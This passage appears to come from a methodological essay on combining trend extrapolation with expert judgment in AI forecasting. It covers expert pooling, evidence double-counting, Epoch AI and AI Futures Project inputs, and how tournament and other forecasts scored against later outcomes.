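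Experts state percentiles more often than means, and the forecaster can match those too. The expert's quartiles are about 0.08, 0.10 and 0.12, so each of the four intervals they define should get 25% of the weight. Only about 13 of the 10,000 draws fall below 0.08. The forecaster must multiply the weight of each of these by 192, and the weight of each of the 8,400 draws above 0.12 by 0.3.

*Perspectives on Constrained Forecasting* stresses that imposing a mean this way is a decision, because the number comes from outside the model's own probabilities. Tilting to 0.10 replaces the trend's mean with the expert's and keeps the rest of the model, without weighing the expert against the trend. A forecaster who wants a compromise has to calculate it first, with one of the pools or Bayes' rule, and then tilt to the result.

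### Economic growth to 2300

The most thorough work combining a model with expert judgment is on economic growth. Rennert, Prest, Pizer and colleagues (2021) needed growth projections to 2300 to estimate the damage from emitting a tonne of carbon dioxide. They worked with Resources for the Future, an American research organisation.

Rennert and colleagues started with a statistical model by Ulrich Müller, James Stock and Mark Watson. The model uses data on 113 countries from 1900 to 2017 and produces 2,000 equally likely paths of income per person. Some paths were absurd. For example, growth of 5% a year until 2300 would bring world income to more than $10 billion per person. Rennert and colleagues limited such paths to a range based on historical extremes and their expert survey. This limit affected less than 1% of the values in each tail.

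For the survey, Rennert and colleagues interviewed ten experts on economic growth for about two hours each. The experts saw historical data but not the model's projections, and gave their 1st, 5th, 50th, 95th and 99th percentiles for income per person in developed countries in 2050, 2100, 2200 and 2300. Rennert and colleagues then fitted a smooth curve to each expert's answers and combined the curves in a linear pool, which is a weighted average of the cumulative probabilities, using the weights from the test questions.

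One expert's ranges included the end of global civilisation. These ranges stretched the pooled distribution so much that Rennert and colleagues left them out, arguing that such events were outside the survey's scope. Leaving them out may be right for climate policy, but the example shows how strongly a single expert can affect the tails of a linear pool.

The pooled experts expected slower growth than the model and gave narrower ranges for all four years. Long-run growth had a 1st percentile of −0.6% a year and a 99th of 4.4%. Rennert and colleagues raised the survey's weight in a straight line from zero in 2030 to 100% in 2200, because the US National Academies had recommended relying more on experts at longer horizons.

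| Year | Weight on the model | Weight on the experts |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 100% | 0% |
| 2050 | 88% | 12% |
| 2100 | 59% | 41% |
| 2200 and 2300 | 0% | 100% |

Finally, they reweighted the 2,000 paths to match the blended percentiles. Fitting the weights to 2050 disturbs the fit for 2100 and other years, so they used iterative proportional fitting, which adjusts the weights for each year in turn and repeats until all the years match. Of all the weights that would match, it finds the set closest to equal. Every path keeps its country-level detail, including which economies tend to grow together, though the experts had said nothing about individual countries.

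The straight line from 2030 to 2200 and the decision to drop the model entirely by 2200 are both judgments with no data behind them. The principle transfers well to AI inputs, where a recent trend is most reliable for the next few years and arguments about physical limits matter more later. Suppose the forecaster shifts the growth rate steadily from the trend's 0.14 orders of magnitude per year now to the expert's 0.10 in twenty years. The gain after ten years is 20×, compared with 16× for a fixed rate of 0.12. After twenty years, both give about 250×.

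## Counting the same evidence twice

If the expert arrived at 0.10 partly by looking at the trend, using Bayes' rule to combine that estimate with the trend as if they were independent double-counts the trend data. This makes the forecast too precise and pulls it towards the shared data, and the error isn't visible in the calculation.

Suppose a forecaster first believes that price-performance improves by 0.08 ± 0.04 OOM a year, then sees the fitted trend of 0.14 ± 0.02 and correctly updates to 0.128 ± 0.018. A colleague asks for the forecaster's view, uses it as a prior and updates it on the same trend.

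| Times the trend counts | OOM a year | Gain after 10 years (95% range) |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.080 ± 0.040 | 6.3× (1.0 to 38) |
| Once | 0.128 ± 0.018 | 19× (8.5 to 43) |
| Twice | 0.133 ± 0.013 | 22× (12 to 39) |
| Ten times | 0.139 ± 0.006 | 24× (18 to 32) |

The second update barely moves the centre but cuts the margin by a quarter. A margin of 0.013 would be right if a second price record, as precise as the first, had also shown 0.14.

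Since updating multiplies the prior by the likelihood, dividing the likelihood out again recovers the first belief. For normal distributions, this means subtracting precisions:

1/σ₀² = 3,125 − 2,500 = 625, so σ₀ = 0.04

μ₀ = (0.128 × 3,125 − 0.14 × 2,500) / 625 = 0.08

The division works with exact numbers but badly with the ones people actually give, because people don't know their own uncertainty to the third decimal place. If the forecaster had reported a margin of 0.019, the division would give a first belief of 0.017 ± 0.061. With a margin of 0.020, there would be no precision left to recover.

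The subtraction is more useful as a check. The chip expert's margin of 0.03 corresponds to a precision of 1,111, less than the trend's 2,500. Someone who had absorbed the whole trend at face value would have a precision of at least 2,500, so this expert either saw only some of the data or doesn't fully trust it.

### Partly shared evidence

Winkler (1981), in *Combining Probability Distributions from Dependent Information Sources*, handles partial overlap through the correlation ρ between the two sources' errors. If s is the trend's standard error and σ the expert's standard deviation, then

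expert's weight = (s² − ρsσ) / (s² + σ² − 2ρsσ)

combined variance = (1 − ρ²)s²σ² / (s² + σ² − 2ρsσ)

When ρ = 0, these are the ordinary precision weights. If the trend and the expert both use their evidence efficiently, ρ also measures how much evidence they share. A fraction ρσ/s of the expert's precision then comes from data that the trend already includes.

| Correlation | Expert's evidence already in the trend | Expert's weight | Combined rate (OOM a year) |
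|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 31% | 0.128 ± 0.017 |
| 0.25 | 38% | 25% | 0.130 ± 0.018 |
| 0.5 | 75% | 14% | 0.134 ± 0.020 |
| 0.67 | 100% | 0% | 0.140 ± 0.020 |
| 0.8 | not possible | −24% | 0.149 ± 0.020 |

At a correlation of 0.67, the expert's estimate adds nothing to the trend and gets no weight. At higher correlations the weight turns negative, and the combined rate lies above both estimates. This is strange but sound. At 0.8, the expert's error is on average 1.2 times the trend's error and in the same direction, so an expert estimate below the trend suggests that both are too low. Few forecasters would trust a correlation enough to use a negative weight.

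The formula also gives the correct answer in the exact case, where the forecaster reached 0.128 ± 0.018 after seeing the trend. This forecaster's errors correlate at 0.89 with the trend's. At that correlation, the formula gives the trend no further weight and leaves the forecaster's estimate unchanged.

Knowing the shared evidence itself is more useful than knowing the correlation. Suppose the correlation is 0.5, so three-quarters of the expert's evidence is also in the trend. If the shared part is the slow years and showed 0.10, the expert's private evidence also points to 0.10, and the correct combination is 0.136. If the shared part showed 0.14, the private evidence must point to about −0.02, and the correct combination is 0.124. Winkler's formula gives 0.134 in both cases because it doesn't use this information. The second case is hard to believe because the expert's private evidence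 would point to rising prices, so a forecaster who got that result should suspect that the expert had discounted the trend.

Winkler found the combined distribution quite sensitive to the degree of dependence, which past data are rarely enough to estimate precisely. If twenty earlier pairs of errors show a correlation of 0.5, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 0.07 to 0.77, and the expert's weight anywhere from 29% to −17%. *Sample Complexity of Forecast Aggregation* (2022) proves more generally that when experts' information can overlap in any way, learning the best combination takes an exponentially large number of past cases. When the experts are independent given the outcome, the number needed has an upper limit that doesn't depend on how many experts there are. *A Heuristic for Combining Correlated Experts When There Are Few Data* mentions the errors added by estimating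 skill and correlation as one explanation for why simple averages perform so well.

### How many experts a panel is worth

Much of the early theory ignored dependence. Morris, in *Combining Expert Judgments* (1977), proved that a decision maker should multiply a calibrated expert's distribution by their own prior and rescale. This counts evidence twice when the two distributions draw on the same data. Ouchi (2004), in *A Literature Review on the Use of Expert Opinion in Probabilistic Risk*, notes that many later studies also assumed independence because it was practical.

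Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed how much this can matter. If J equally good experts have errors with a correlation of ρ between each pair, they are worth only

n = J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ)

independent experts. However many experts join, n never exceeds 1/ρ. At a correlation of 0.5, ten experts are worth 1.8 independent ones and a hundred are worth 1.98. Morrison and Schmittlein (1991), in *How Many Forecasters Do You Really Have?*, sum up what another correlated expert usually adds as very little.

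Suppose ten chip experts each estimate 0.10 ± 0.03, and none of them has seen the trend. Treating them as independent gives the panel 82% of the weight and a combined rate of 0.107 ± 0.009. If the correlation between their errors is 0.5, the panel should get 45%, and the combined rate is 0.122 ± 0.015. So a forecaster can double-count evidence the experts share with each other, even after keeping the experts and the trend completely separate.

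Broomell and Budescu, in *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, collect correlations from several fields.

| Experts | Correlation | Worth of ten experts |
|---|---|---|
| *Time* magazine staff forecasting advertising pages | 0.60 | 1.6 |
| Medicine | 0.76 to 0.79 | 1.2 to 1.3 |
| Economic modelling | 0.82 to 0.96 | 1.0 to 1.2 |
| Sports forecasting | 0.84 to 0.97 | 1.0 to 1.2 |

These figures may exaggerate the problem. The formula uses the correlation between errors, but some of the studies may have measured the correlation between forecasts, which is also high when everyone is right.

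Broomell and Budescu also model why experts' opinions are correlated. The most important factor is the correlation between the cues, or pieces of information, that the experts rely on. If one expert looks only at chip prices and another only at transistor density, and neither makes random errors, the correlation between their opinions equals the correlation between the two series. Asking people who follow different series therefore helps only if the series don't move together. For the same reason, a forecaster adding an expert may do better with someone who disagrees with the others for independent reasons than with the most accurate person available.

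### Epoch AI's estimate of Moore's law

The clearest case in AI forecasting is Epoch AI's 2022 projection of training compute, in which growth eventually slows to its pace before deep learning. Epoch AI thought the margin of error on its fitted estimate of that earlier pace was too wide, given how well established Moore's law is. So it took the geometric mean of the fitted rate and the rate implied by a 20-month doubling time, to "artificially increase our precision".

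Sevilla and colleagues estimate the older doubling time at 21.3 months, with a range of 17.0 to 29.3. Averaging every value in that range with a fixed 20 months narrows it to between 18.4 and 24.2. On a logarithmic scale, the new range is exactly half as wide, the same reduction in uncertainty as if the data had covered 76 AI systems instead of 19.

The halved margin is too narrow even if the 20-month figure is independent evidence. An independent estimate deserves half the weight only if it is as uncertain as the fitted one, and averaging two such estimates divides the margin by √2, not 2. Averaging would halve the margin only if the 20-month figure were exact, and in that case Epoch AI should have used that figure alone.

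Whether it also double-counts depends on where the 20-month figure came from, which the published account does not make clear. Epoch AI calls it the usual rate for Moore's law. But Sevilla and colleagues describe Moore's law as a doubling about every two years, and they summarise their own fit to the same 19 systems as "roughly 20 months". If the figure came from that fit, Epoch AI averaged an estimate with a rounded copy of itself, and the range should not have narrowed at all. If it came from decades of transistor counts, it was mostly separate evidence.

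The double counting has little practical effect on the projection. Forty years at the slow rate would produce a range 3.6 OOM wide with the original margin and 1.9 OOM wide with the narrowed one. Epoch AI's published range for 2070 is 8.7 OOM wide, so most of its uncertainty comes from other sources, including when growth slows. The double counting would matter more to someone who took only the slow growth rate from the projection and used it in another model.

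### Doubling times chosen after seeing the data

Claude Opus 4.6 influenced the AI Futures Project's early 2026 forecast update in three places. The forecasters added it to their model as a new data point, it helped persuade them to shorten their doubling times, and it impressed Daniel Kokotajlo enough that he cut the time horizon required of an Automated Coder.

Using the same evidence for more than one input can be legitimate. A measurement can inform both the current horizon and its growth rate, because a trend line has a level and a slope. Opus 4.6 is also evidence about a third quantity, the required horizon, if the model was more useful than its measured horizon would suggest. But if it was impressive only because its horizon was long, Kokotajlo counted the same measurement again. We can't tell from the stated reason which of these is true.

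Even the legitimate version can make a forecast look more precise than it is. When a forecaster fits a line to evenly spaced data, the errors in the line's slope and final level have a correlation of about 0.87, because a last point that is too high raises both. A simulation that draws the level and the slope separately leaves out this correlation. For a forecast half as far ahead as the record is long, the margin of error from these two sources will then be about 27% too small.

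The project's three methods of dating the Automated Coder also overlap, since they share projections of compute and staff. Lifland and colleagues report that they tried not to look at results while choosing inputs, though Eli Lifland did see the output of the simplified coding-uplift model before setting the inputs for that method. This precaution helps guard against steering the methods towards one answer, but it doesn't remove the overlap. If the errors of the three methods have a correlation of 0.7, which is a guess, together they provide as much evidence as 1.25 independent methods.

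Opinions can overlap in the same way. Kokotajlo deferred to Lifland and another researcher on the doubling time for coding uplift. That is sensible for someone forming a personal view, but a reader who then averages the group's estimates counts the same opinions twice. If one forecaster moves halfway to a colleague's estimate and a reader averages their two estimates, the colleague's opinion gets 75% of the weight.

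### Forecasters who read the same trends

The 2022 forecasting tournament that Hadshar describes shows how evidence spreads through a panel. Each of the main questions about AI inputs was answered by 31 or 32 superforecasters, working in teams that exchanged arguments in writing. In their summaries, they cited historical price trends, an industry report on the future of chips and an AI Impacts post on whether spending can keep growing. Some forecasters used outdated price data and unknowingly predicted that future prices would be higher than present ones.

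The forecasters had therefore certainly used public trends and influenced each other, but we don't know how much this correlated their errors. At a correlation of 0.3, 32 forecasters provide about as much information as three independent ones, and at 0.5, about as much as two. By 2023, Epoch AI's estimate of FLOP per dollar was already outside the group's 90% range. Shared old data could explain such a miss, but so could the question's wording, which specified retail prices when large buyers pay less.

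A forecaster who combined the group's answer with a fitted price trend would count some of the same prices twice. AI Futures Project gives a little weight to the short timelines of AI company researchers, and it is less clear whether this counts evidence twice. The researchers may have seen unreleased models, which no public trend includes, but they have probably also seen METR's chart.

### One slowdown, three discounts

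A forecaster can also count a reason twice, just as with a dataset. Suppose the forecaster in the running example believes that chips are getting harder to improve. That belief could justify lowering the rate from 0.14 to 0.12, adding a 40% chance that growth falls to 0.05, or capping the total gain at 2 OOM. The table shows the effect on the typical gain (the geometric mean across scenarios), leaving out the margin on each rate.

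| Where the reason enters | Typical gain after 20 years |
|---|---|
| Nowhere | 631× |
| Rate only | 251× |
| Scenario weights only | 120× |
| Ceiling only | 100× |
| All three | 40× |

Each adjustment looks moderate and has a sensible justification. Together they remove 1.2 orders of magnitude, while the largest alone would remove 0.8. A forecaster who uses all three needs a separate reason for each, such as a slower pace of new designs, a possible trade war and a limit on energy efficiency.

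Applying one reason to several inputs does not multiply the discount if the inputs' growth rates add. In Hadshar's account, the tournament teams argued that growth was hard to sustain in chip prices, spending and algorithms. Halving all three growth rates only halves their total. The risk is that a simulation will draw the three slowdowns independently, although a single recession could cause all of them.

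Hadshar also tested applying Cotra's caution about algorithms to the tournament's forecasts. Multiplying by 1.7, Hadshar's guess at Cotra's adjustment, lengthened the superforecasters' median halving time from 1.6 years to 2.7. But forecasts at or below the median already assumed that progress would slow. The combined result is about twice the 16-month halving time in the original image-classification data. The two reasons for expecting a longer halving time differ in principle, since Cotra's concerned the gap between narrow benchmarks and transformative AI, but some superforecasters may have had general doubts that covered both. Hadshar presented the calculation only as a robustness check, and it changed the model's output little.

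Cotra came closer to using one reason twice, by giving the anchors that need little computation both slower algorithmic progress and lower ceilings on that progress. Less room for improvement justifies a lower ceiling, but a longer halving time depends on the separate claim that the remaining savings are harder to find. With the two-year halving time of the larger anchors, algorithms would reach the human lifetime anchor's ceiling in 13 years instead of 23.

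The AI Futures Project's forecasters have been fairly careful about double counting. Their December 2025 model already assumed slower growth in computing and staff, and Lifland then moved the median from late 2030 to mid-2032 by hand. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* gives two main reasons: shortages of training data, which the model didn't represent separately, and unknown mistakes in the model. The second reason was based on experience with the previous model, whose dates had been too early. The new model had already corrected some of that model's faults, so Lifland made a smaller adjustment instead of repeating the full one, which would have counted the same evidence twice.

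Brendan Halstead, another of the forecasters, drew the same distinction in mid-2026. Halstead argued that AI systems' poor judgment and imperfect alignment might limit the automation of coding, but that they had already been holding back coding uplift, so the measured trend included their effect. Halstead saw a case for a further discount only if these problems improved more slowly than technical skill and became the main constraint. Before discounting a trend for any proposed slowdown, it helps to ask whether the cause was already at work while the data were accumulating.

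### Keeping the evidence separate

The simplest remedy is to record people's beliefs before showing them the data. If the forecaster in the exact case had written down 0.08 ± 0.04 first, nobody would need to divide out the data's effect. This works less well for specialists, who have usually seen the important charts already. An interviewer can test for that by asking how fast prices fell over the past decade. An expert who answers 0.14 or names the paper already knows the trend.

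Such an expert can still answer the narrower question of what they know about the next ten years that past prices don't show. They might say that a delayed factory will lower growth by 0.03 OOM a year, give or take 0.03. The forecaster adds this change to the trend and gets 0.11 ± 0.036. The margin is wider than the trend's because the expert has described a change in the quantity, not measured the same quantity again. This approach depends on the expert separating new knowledge from a general feeling about where the trend is going, which many people can't do reliably.

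Palley and Soll proposed a way to remove shared information without asking anyone to identify it. In *Extracting the Wisdom of Crowds When Information Is Shared* (2019), they ask each person for an estimate and for a prediction of the average estimate that the others will give. People rely more heavily on shared information when predicting others' answers, so the gap between the two averages shows which way the shared information is pulling. Their method, called pivoting, moves the estimate away from that pull. Rilling (2024), in *Neutral Pivoting*, gives two versions, where f is the average estimate and g the average prediction of others:

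minimal pivot = 2f − g

neutral pivot = 3f − 2g

Suppose a large group of chip experts all know the published rate of 0.14, but their private knowledge points on average to the true future rate of 0.10. Let k be the share of experts with private knowledge multiplied by the weight they give it. The average estimate, f, is then a fraction k of the way from 0.14 to 0.10, and the average prediction of others' estimates, g, is k² of the way. With k = 0.5, f is 0.12 and g is 0.13, so the minimal pivot gives 0.11 and the neutral pivot gives 0.10. With k = 0.25, the pivots give 0.123 and 0.115, so both correct too little.

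Rilling compared these methods on data from twelve experiments, in which 46 to 165 people judged things like calories, grocery prices and basketball results. Both pivots had smaller errors than the simple average in all twelve. The neutral pivot cut the typical error by 9% for calories and by 30% in one coin-flipping experiment. Rilling also proved that, for a large crowd, the neutral pivot is the strongest correction of this kind that never does worse in expectation than the simple average.

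These conditions are hard to meet for AI inputs. The theory requires a crowd large enough for private errors to cancel, and a panel of ten chip experts is too small. It also assumes that each informed person has separate private information, so the guarantee doesn't hold if all the experts have heard the same rumour about Nvidia's next chip. Both pivots still reduced errors by about 8% in the experiment that came closest to this situation. None of the experiments included questions about growth over decades.

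Pools whose weights sum to one are a simpler protection against double counting. *A Generative Bayesian Model for Aggregating Experts' Probabilities* (2012) models equally good experts and finds that each independent expert keeps the weight they would have alone, so the total weight grows with each added expert. The total stays at the weight of one expert when they are all exact copies of each other. A logarithmic pool with weights that sum to one therefore treats all experts as copies, which is the safe assumption for margins of error but wastes any independent evidence.

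Such a pool avoids the false precision of double-counting, but it still pulls the estimate too far towards the shared data. In the exact case, pooling the forecaster's 0.128 ± 0.018 with the trend at equal weights gives 0.133 ± 0.019. The margin is close to the correct one, but the centre is the same as when the colleague counted the trend twice. The centre returns to 0.128 only if the forecaster gets all the weight.

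The remedy that needs the fewest assumptions is a ledger, a list of which evidence enters where. For the running example, it might look like this:

| Evidence | Where it enters | Where it should not enter again |
|---|---|---|
| Past chip prices | Fitted trend | Expert's belief |
| Factory delays and planned designs | Expert's adjustment to the rate | Scenario weights |
| Chance of a war or trade ban | Scenario weights | Widening factor |
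| Energy needed per operation | Ceiling | Adjustment to the rate |
| Past errors of similar trends | Widening factor | Adjustment to the rate |

A ledger shows where the same evidence has been entered more than once, though it can't measure how much two experts' reading overlaps. The forecaster can use it to remove one item, such as Opus 4.6, undo every change that item made to the inputs, and run the model again. If removing a single measurement moves the date by years, the forecaster should be able to explain what different information it provided for each input.

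## How trends, judgment and blends have scored

Few published AI forecasts record both the fitted trend and the adjusted value, and most of those whose target dates have passed cover the same few years of fast progress. Forecasters of energy costs and product sales have larger samples, but those quantities behave differently from the ones in AI forecasts.

### Inputs from the 2022 tournament

From June to October 2022, 169 people took part in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which asked about threats to humanity and the technologies behind them. Eighty were superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests, and 89 were experts. Three questions were about computing and algorithms, and 31 or 32 superforecasters answered each. Hadshar converted their median answers into inputs for Cotra's Biological Anchors model.

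| Input | Cotra | Superforecasters | Epoch AI's later estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLOP per dollar | 3.8 × 10^18 in 2025 | 7 × 10^17 in 2024 | 4.2 × 10^18 in 2023 |
| Halving time, price of computation | 2.5 years | 4.1 years | 1.7 years |
| Most expensive training run | $1 billion in 2025 | $35 million in 2024 | $50 million in 2022 |
| Doubling time, cost of that run | 2.5 years | 8.4 years | 0.55 years |
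| Halving time, computation needed as algorithms improve | 2 to 3.5 years | 1.6 years | 0.6 years |

All the growth rates in the first two columns were too slow. Multiplying Cotra's three rates gives growth in effective compute of 2.3× a year, assuming an algorithmic halving time of 2.4 years (the average across the anchors). The superforecasters' rates give 2.0×, and Epoch AI's current rates give 15.6×.

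The superforecasters did worst on spending. OpenAI's GPT-4 cost about $50 million to train in 2022, which already exceeded the figure they forecast that year for 2024. They couldn't have known GPT-4's cost, but they did know that Microsoft had invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019. By late 2026, their forecast implies a top training run of $41 million and Cotra's figures imply one of $1.3 billion, while 100 days on the largest known data centre would cost roughly $1.6 billion.

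The teams gave reasons for expecting so little growth. One said training costs had been stuck at around $10 million for several years. Another noted that GPT-3 had cost only $4.6 million, whereas the trend OpenAI reported in 2018 implied a run costing between $200 million and $1.5 billion by 2021. Both had mistaken a short pause for a new trend. Others expected a shortage of training text to keep models small, or thought companies had been spending for status and would soon stop.

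Part of the gap with Cotra comes from mismatched questions. The hardware question was about the retail price of a widely used processor at its release, while Cotra allowed for large buyers paying two to three times less. That explains most of the fivefold difference in starting prices. Cotra's rate of improvement also included savings specific to machine learning, which the tournament's question left out. On algorithms, the superforecasters predicted progress in image classification up to 2030, while Cotra needed a rate for transformative AI (TAI) up to 2100. The superforecasters were answering an easier question, so their closer figure for algorithms is only weak evidence of better judgment.

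Some of the hardware error came simply from outdated starting prices. The question's description cited a Wikipedia article that contained them, and many forecasters used no other source. One team reported that five of its eight members had worked from faulty data. Extrapolating from the wrong starting price gives a wrong forecast even with a good growth rate, and neither pooling forecasts nor widening the margin on the rate would have revealed the problem.

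### The same model with two sets of inputs

Hadshar ran Cotra's model with the superforecasters' medians, and again with the fast and slow ends of their 90% ranges. The table gives the probability that, by each date, developers can afford enough computation to train TAI.

| Inputs | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 | Implied median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra's best guess | 8% | 46% | 78% | about 2050 |
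| Superforecasters, fast end | 6% | 32% | 71% | about 2065 |
| Superforecasters, median | 3% | 20% | 60% | about 2090 |
| Superforecasters, slow end | 1% | 7% | 31% | after 2100 |

Even the superforecasters' fast inputs give later dates than Cotra's best guess. The tournament's experts had wider ranges, and their fast inputs give a 51% probability by 2050, slightly above Cotra's 46%.

If one ignores the model's ceilings and treats 2024 and 2025 as the same starting date, the superforecasters' median inputs give 3.9 orders of magnitude (OOM) less effective compute by 2050 than Cotra's. Lower starting levels account for 2.2 OOM, slower price declines for 1.2 and slower spending growth for 2.1, while faster algorithms offset 1.6. This gap changes the probability by only 26 percentage points because the training requirement is so uncertain.

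The superforecasters wouldn't have endorsed any of these dates. Asked directly, they gave a 3.75% chance of TAI by 2070, while Cotra's model gave about 35% with their inputs. The direct question defined TAI as a year in which the world economy is more than 15% above its previous peak. They also gave a 3% chance of growth that fast by 2100, which is inconsistent because the chance by 2100 can't be lower than the chance by 2070. They gave a 13% chance by 2070 of artificial general intelligence, which the survey defined as cheap AI that can fully substitute for human labour or something equally transformative. Because these answers vary so much with wording, the narrow questions about prices and spending are a fairer test, and the superforecasters did badly on those too.

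### Resolved questions

The organisers have since scored 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. Both groups underestimated AI, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. The table shows the probability each group gave to what happened.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
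| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

They were too optimistic about climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, compared with forecasts of 0.32 and 0.60 million. A general habit of expecting slow progress can't explain these results, because the same people, answering at the same time, were too pessimistic about one technology and too optimistic about others.

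The organisers also compared the forecasters with two simple rules, predicting no change and extending the current trend. Individual superforecasters and experts failed to beat either rule, though they easily beat a sample of the educated public. Taking the median of many forecasts improved accuracy by roughly one standard deviation. The medians showed weak signs of beating the no-change rule, but no signs of beating trend extrapolation.

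This is the tournament's most direct comparison between judgment and extrapolation, and extrapolation did at least as well. But the result covers all 38 questions, many of which favour simple rules because they asked about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. A no-change rule would have done terribly on the AI benchmarks, though. The Forecasting Research Institute also found almost no correlation between accuracy on these questions and beliefs about long-term risk, so the scores don't help much in choosing whose view of 2050 to trust.

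### Cotra's forecast for the end of 2026

In January 2026, Cotra forecast a 24-hour time horizon. In November, Kinniment and colleagues reported a time horizon of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks, which can be used to score both the forecast and the trends it drew on. The errors are easiest to compare in doublings.

| Forecast for the end of 2026 | Time horizon | Error against 27 hours |
|---|---|---|
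| Trend since 2019 | just under 20 hours | about 0.4 doublings too low |
| Cotra, January | 24 hours | 0.2 doublings too low |
| Recent four-month doubling time | 40 hours | 0.6 doublings too high |
| Cotra, February | over 100 hours | at least 1.9 doublings too high |

The January forecast of 24 hours was in effect a blend of the two trends on a logarithmic scale, with about a quarter of the weight on the fast trend. A weight of just over 40% on the fast trend would have given 27 hours.

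The ranking could easily change. The forecast was for the end of December, but METR reported its figure on 20 November. Six more weeks at one doubling every 3.6 months would bring the horizon to 35 hours, which is closer to 40 than to 24. However, the horizon rises only when a better model is released, so it may not move in that time. Uncertainty about how long the tasks take people matters even more. ErnestScribbler found that counting failed human attempts would raise horizons by 28% to 47%. With the possible systematic error of a factor of 2.3, the 27-hour figure could be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours, a range that includes the slow trend, the fast trend and Cotra's blend.

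Cotra's February guess of over 100 hours "if we could measure this" is harder to score. Cotra explained on the blog Planned Obsolescence that METR's old test had 19 software tasks that would take people more than eight hours, and that Claude Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of them at least once and four reliably. Cotra doubted that METR could build enough longer tasks of the same kind to measure horizons through the end of the year. A model that reaches 27 hours on harder tasks would probably score higher on the old ones. The February guess still looks too high, but by less than the table suggests.

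### Todd's scores for 2025 and 2026

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts did somewhat better. AI company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd's rule of thumb is that what they expected within six months happened within six to eighteen months.

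| Quantity | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
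| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Todd was more optimistic about AI progress than most other forecasters. Todd forecast an 80% time horizon of 6 hours, which seemed on track in October, and revenue of $225 billion by the end of 2026, which may turn out too high. Most forecasters, including Todd, correctly predicted that AI would have no large effect on employment or GDP by now.

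The biggest surprise was in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve an unsolved problem such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. Todd had given AI a 7% chance of solving one of the Millennium problems by the end of 2027. In September 2026, OpenAI published an AI-produced solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem. Both forecasts were pure judgment, because there was no data on partial progress towards solving these problems to fit a trend to. They missed by more than almost any forecast of a quantity that had past data to plot.

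Todd attributes the other misses to blending two trends. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster pace since 2024 would last, so Todd often chose a number halfway between the fast trend and a return to the old one, but the fast trend continued. METR's data show how large an error this can produce. Starting from about one hour in March 2025, 20 months of growth gives 7 hours at the old seven-month doubling time, 32 hours at the four-month doubling time, and 15 hours at the average of the two growth rates. The reported figure was 27 hours.

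But if the evidence in early 2025 supported even odds on the two trends, a forecaster who gave even odds made no mistake, even though the fast trend won. Reporting 15 hours with a narrow margin would have been a mistake, because 7 and 32 hours were both more likely. A mixture with half the weight on each trend would have shown both possibilities. Todd's forecasts for LEAP, a forecasting panel that Todd joined in August 2025, included intervals. Two of the five outcomes fell outside them, both on the fast side, but five forecasts are too few to tell whether the intervals were too narrow.

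Todd also blames the scale. When benchmark scores are low, progress is closer to multiplicative than additive, so going from 2% to 4% is as big a step as going from 10% to 20%. A forecast that adds two points a year to such a score will be far too low, even if the underlying trend never changes. This is an error in fitting the trend, so it shouldn't count against extrapolation or judgment about slowdowns.

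By the end of 2025 Todd had corrected both errors, and the later forecasts were more accurate.

### Forecasts that expected too much

Unlike the superforecasters, AI 2027 predicted fast progress, but progress in 2025 ran at only about 65% of the predicted pace. According to Lifland and Kokotajlo, the scenario predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. It reached 74.5%. Respondents to a separate survey expected 88% by the end of the year, and the actual score was 81%.

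The errors went in both directions. OpenAI's annual revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the scenario's $18 billion, and the survey's respondents underestimated the leading companies' combined revenue by about half. A forecaster could therefore appear to have overestimated or underestimated the pace of progress in the same year, depending on which quantity the scorer picked.

The result also depends on the method of averaging. Lifland and Kokotajlo's 65% comes from averaging over categories of prediction, the method they prefer. Averaging over individual predictions gives 75%, and their median is 84%. The choice can noticeably shift a later date, since a two-year scenario takes 3.1 years at 65% of its pace and 2.4 years at 84%.

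METR's 80% time horizon grew at 1.04 times the pace in a central run of the model behind AI 2027. The ratio was 0.66 against the curve that AI 2027 originally displayed, but that curve was plotted incorrectly. This part of the forecast, which built acceleration into a fitted trend, therefore did well over its first year. One year is a weak test of the acceleration, though, because the accelerating and steady curves are still close together at that point.

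Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that forecasters have been wrong to score themselves against benchmarks. OpenAI and Google have released data on how their own staff use AI, and the tasks that AI completes reliably there are far shorter than benchmarks suggest. Naam's extrapolation from benchmark scores puts the best model's 80% time horizon at 26.7 hours on 1 September 2026. The central estimates from real work are about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google, so the extrapolated horizon is 133 times as long as OpenAI's and 177 times as long as Google's.

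These ratios overstate the difference, because the model each company measured wasn't necessarily the best one overall. With matched models, Naam gets ratios of 33 and 41. Some real assignments may also be impossible, an objection Naam acknowledges. If a tenth of the tasks are impossible, an AI needs to complete 89% of the others to reach 80% overall. If more than a fifth are impossible, it can't reach 80% at any task length.

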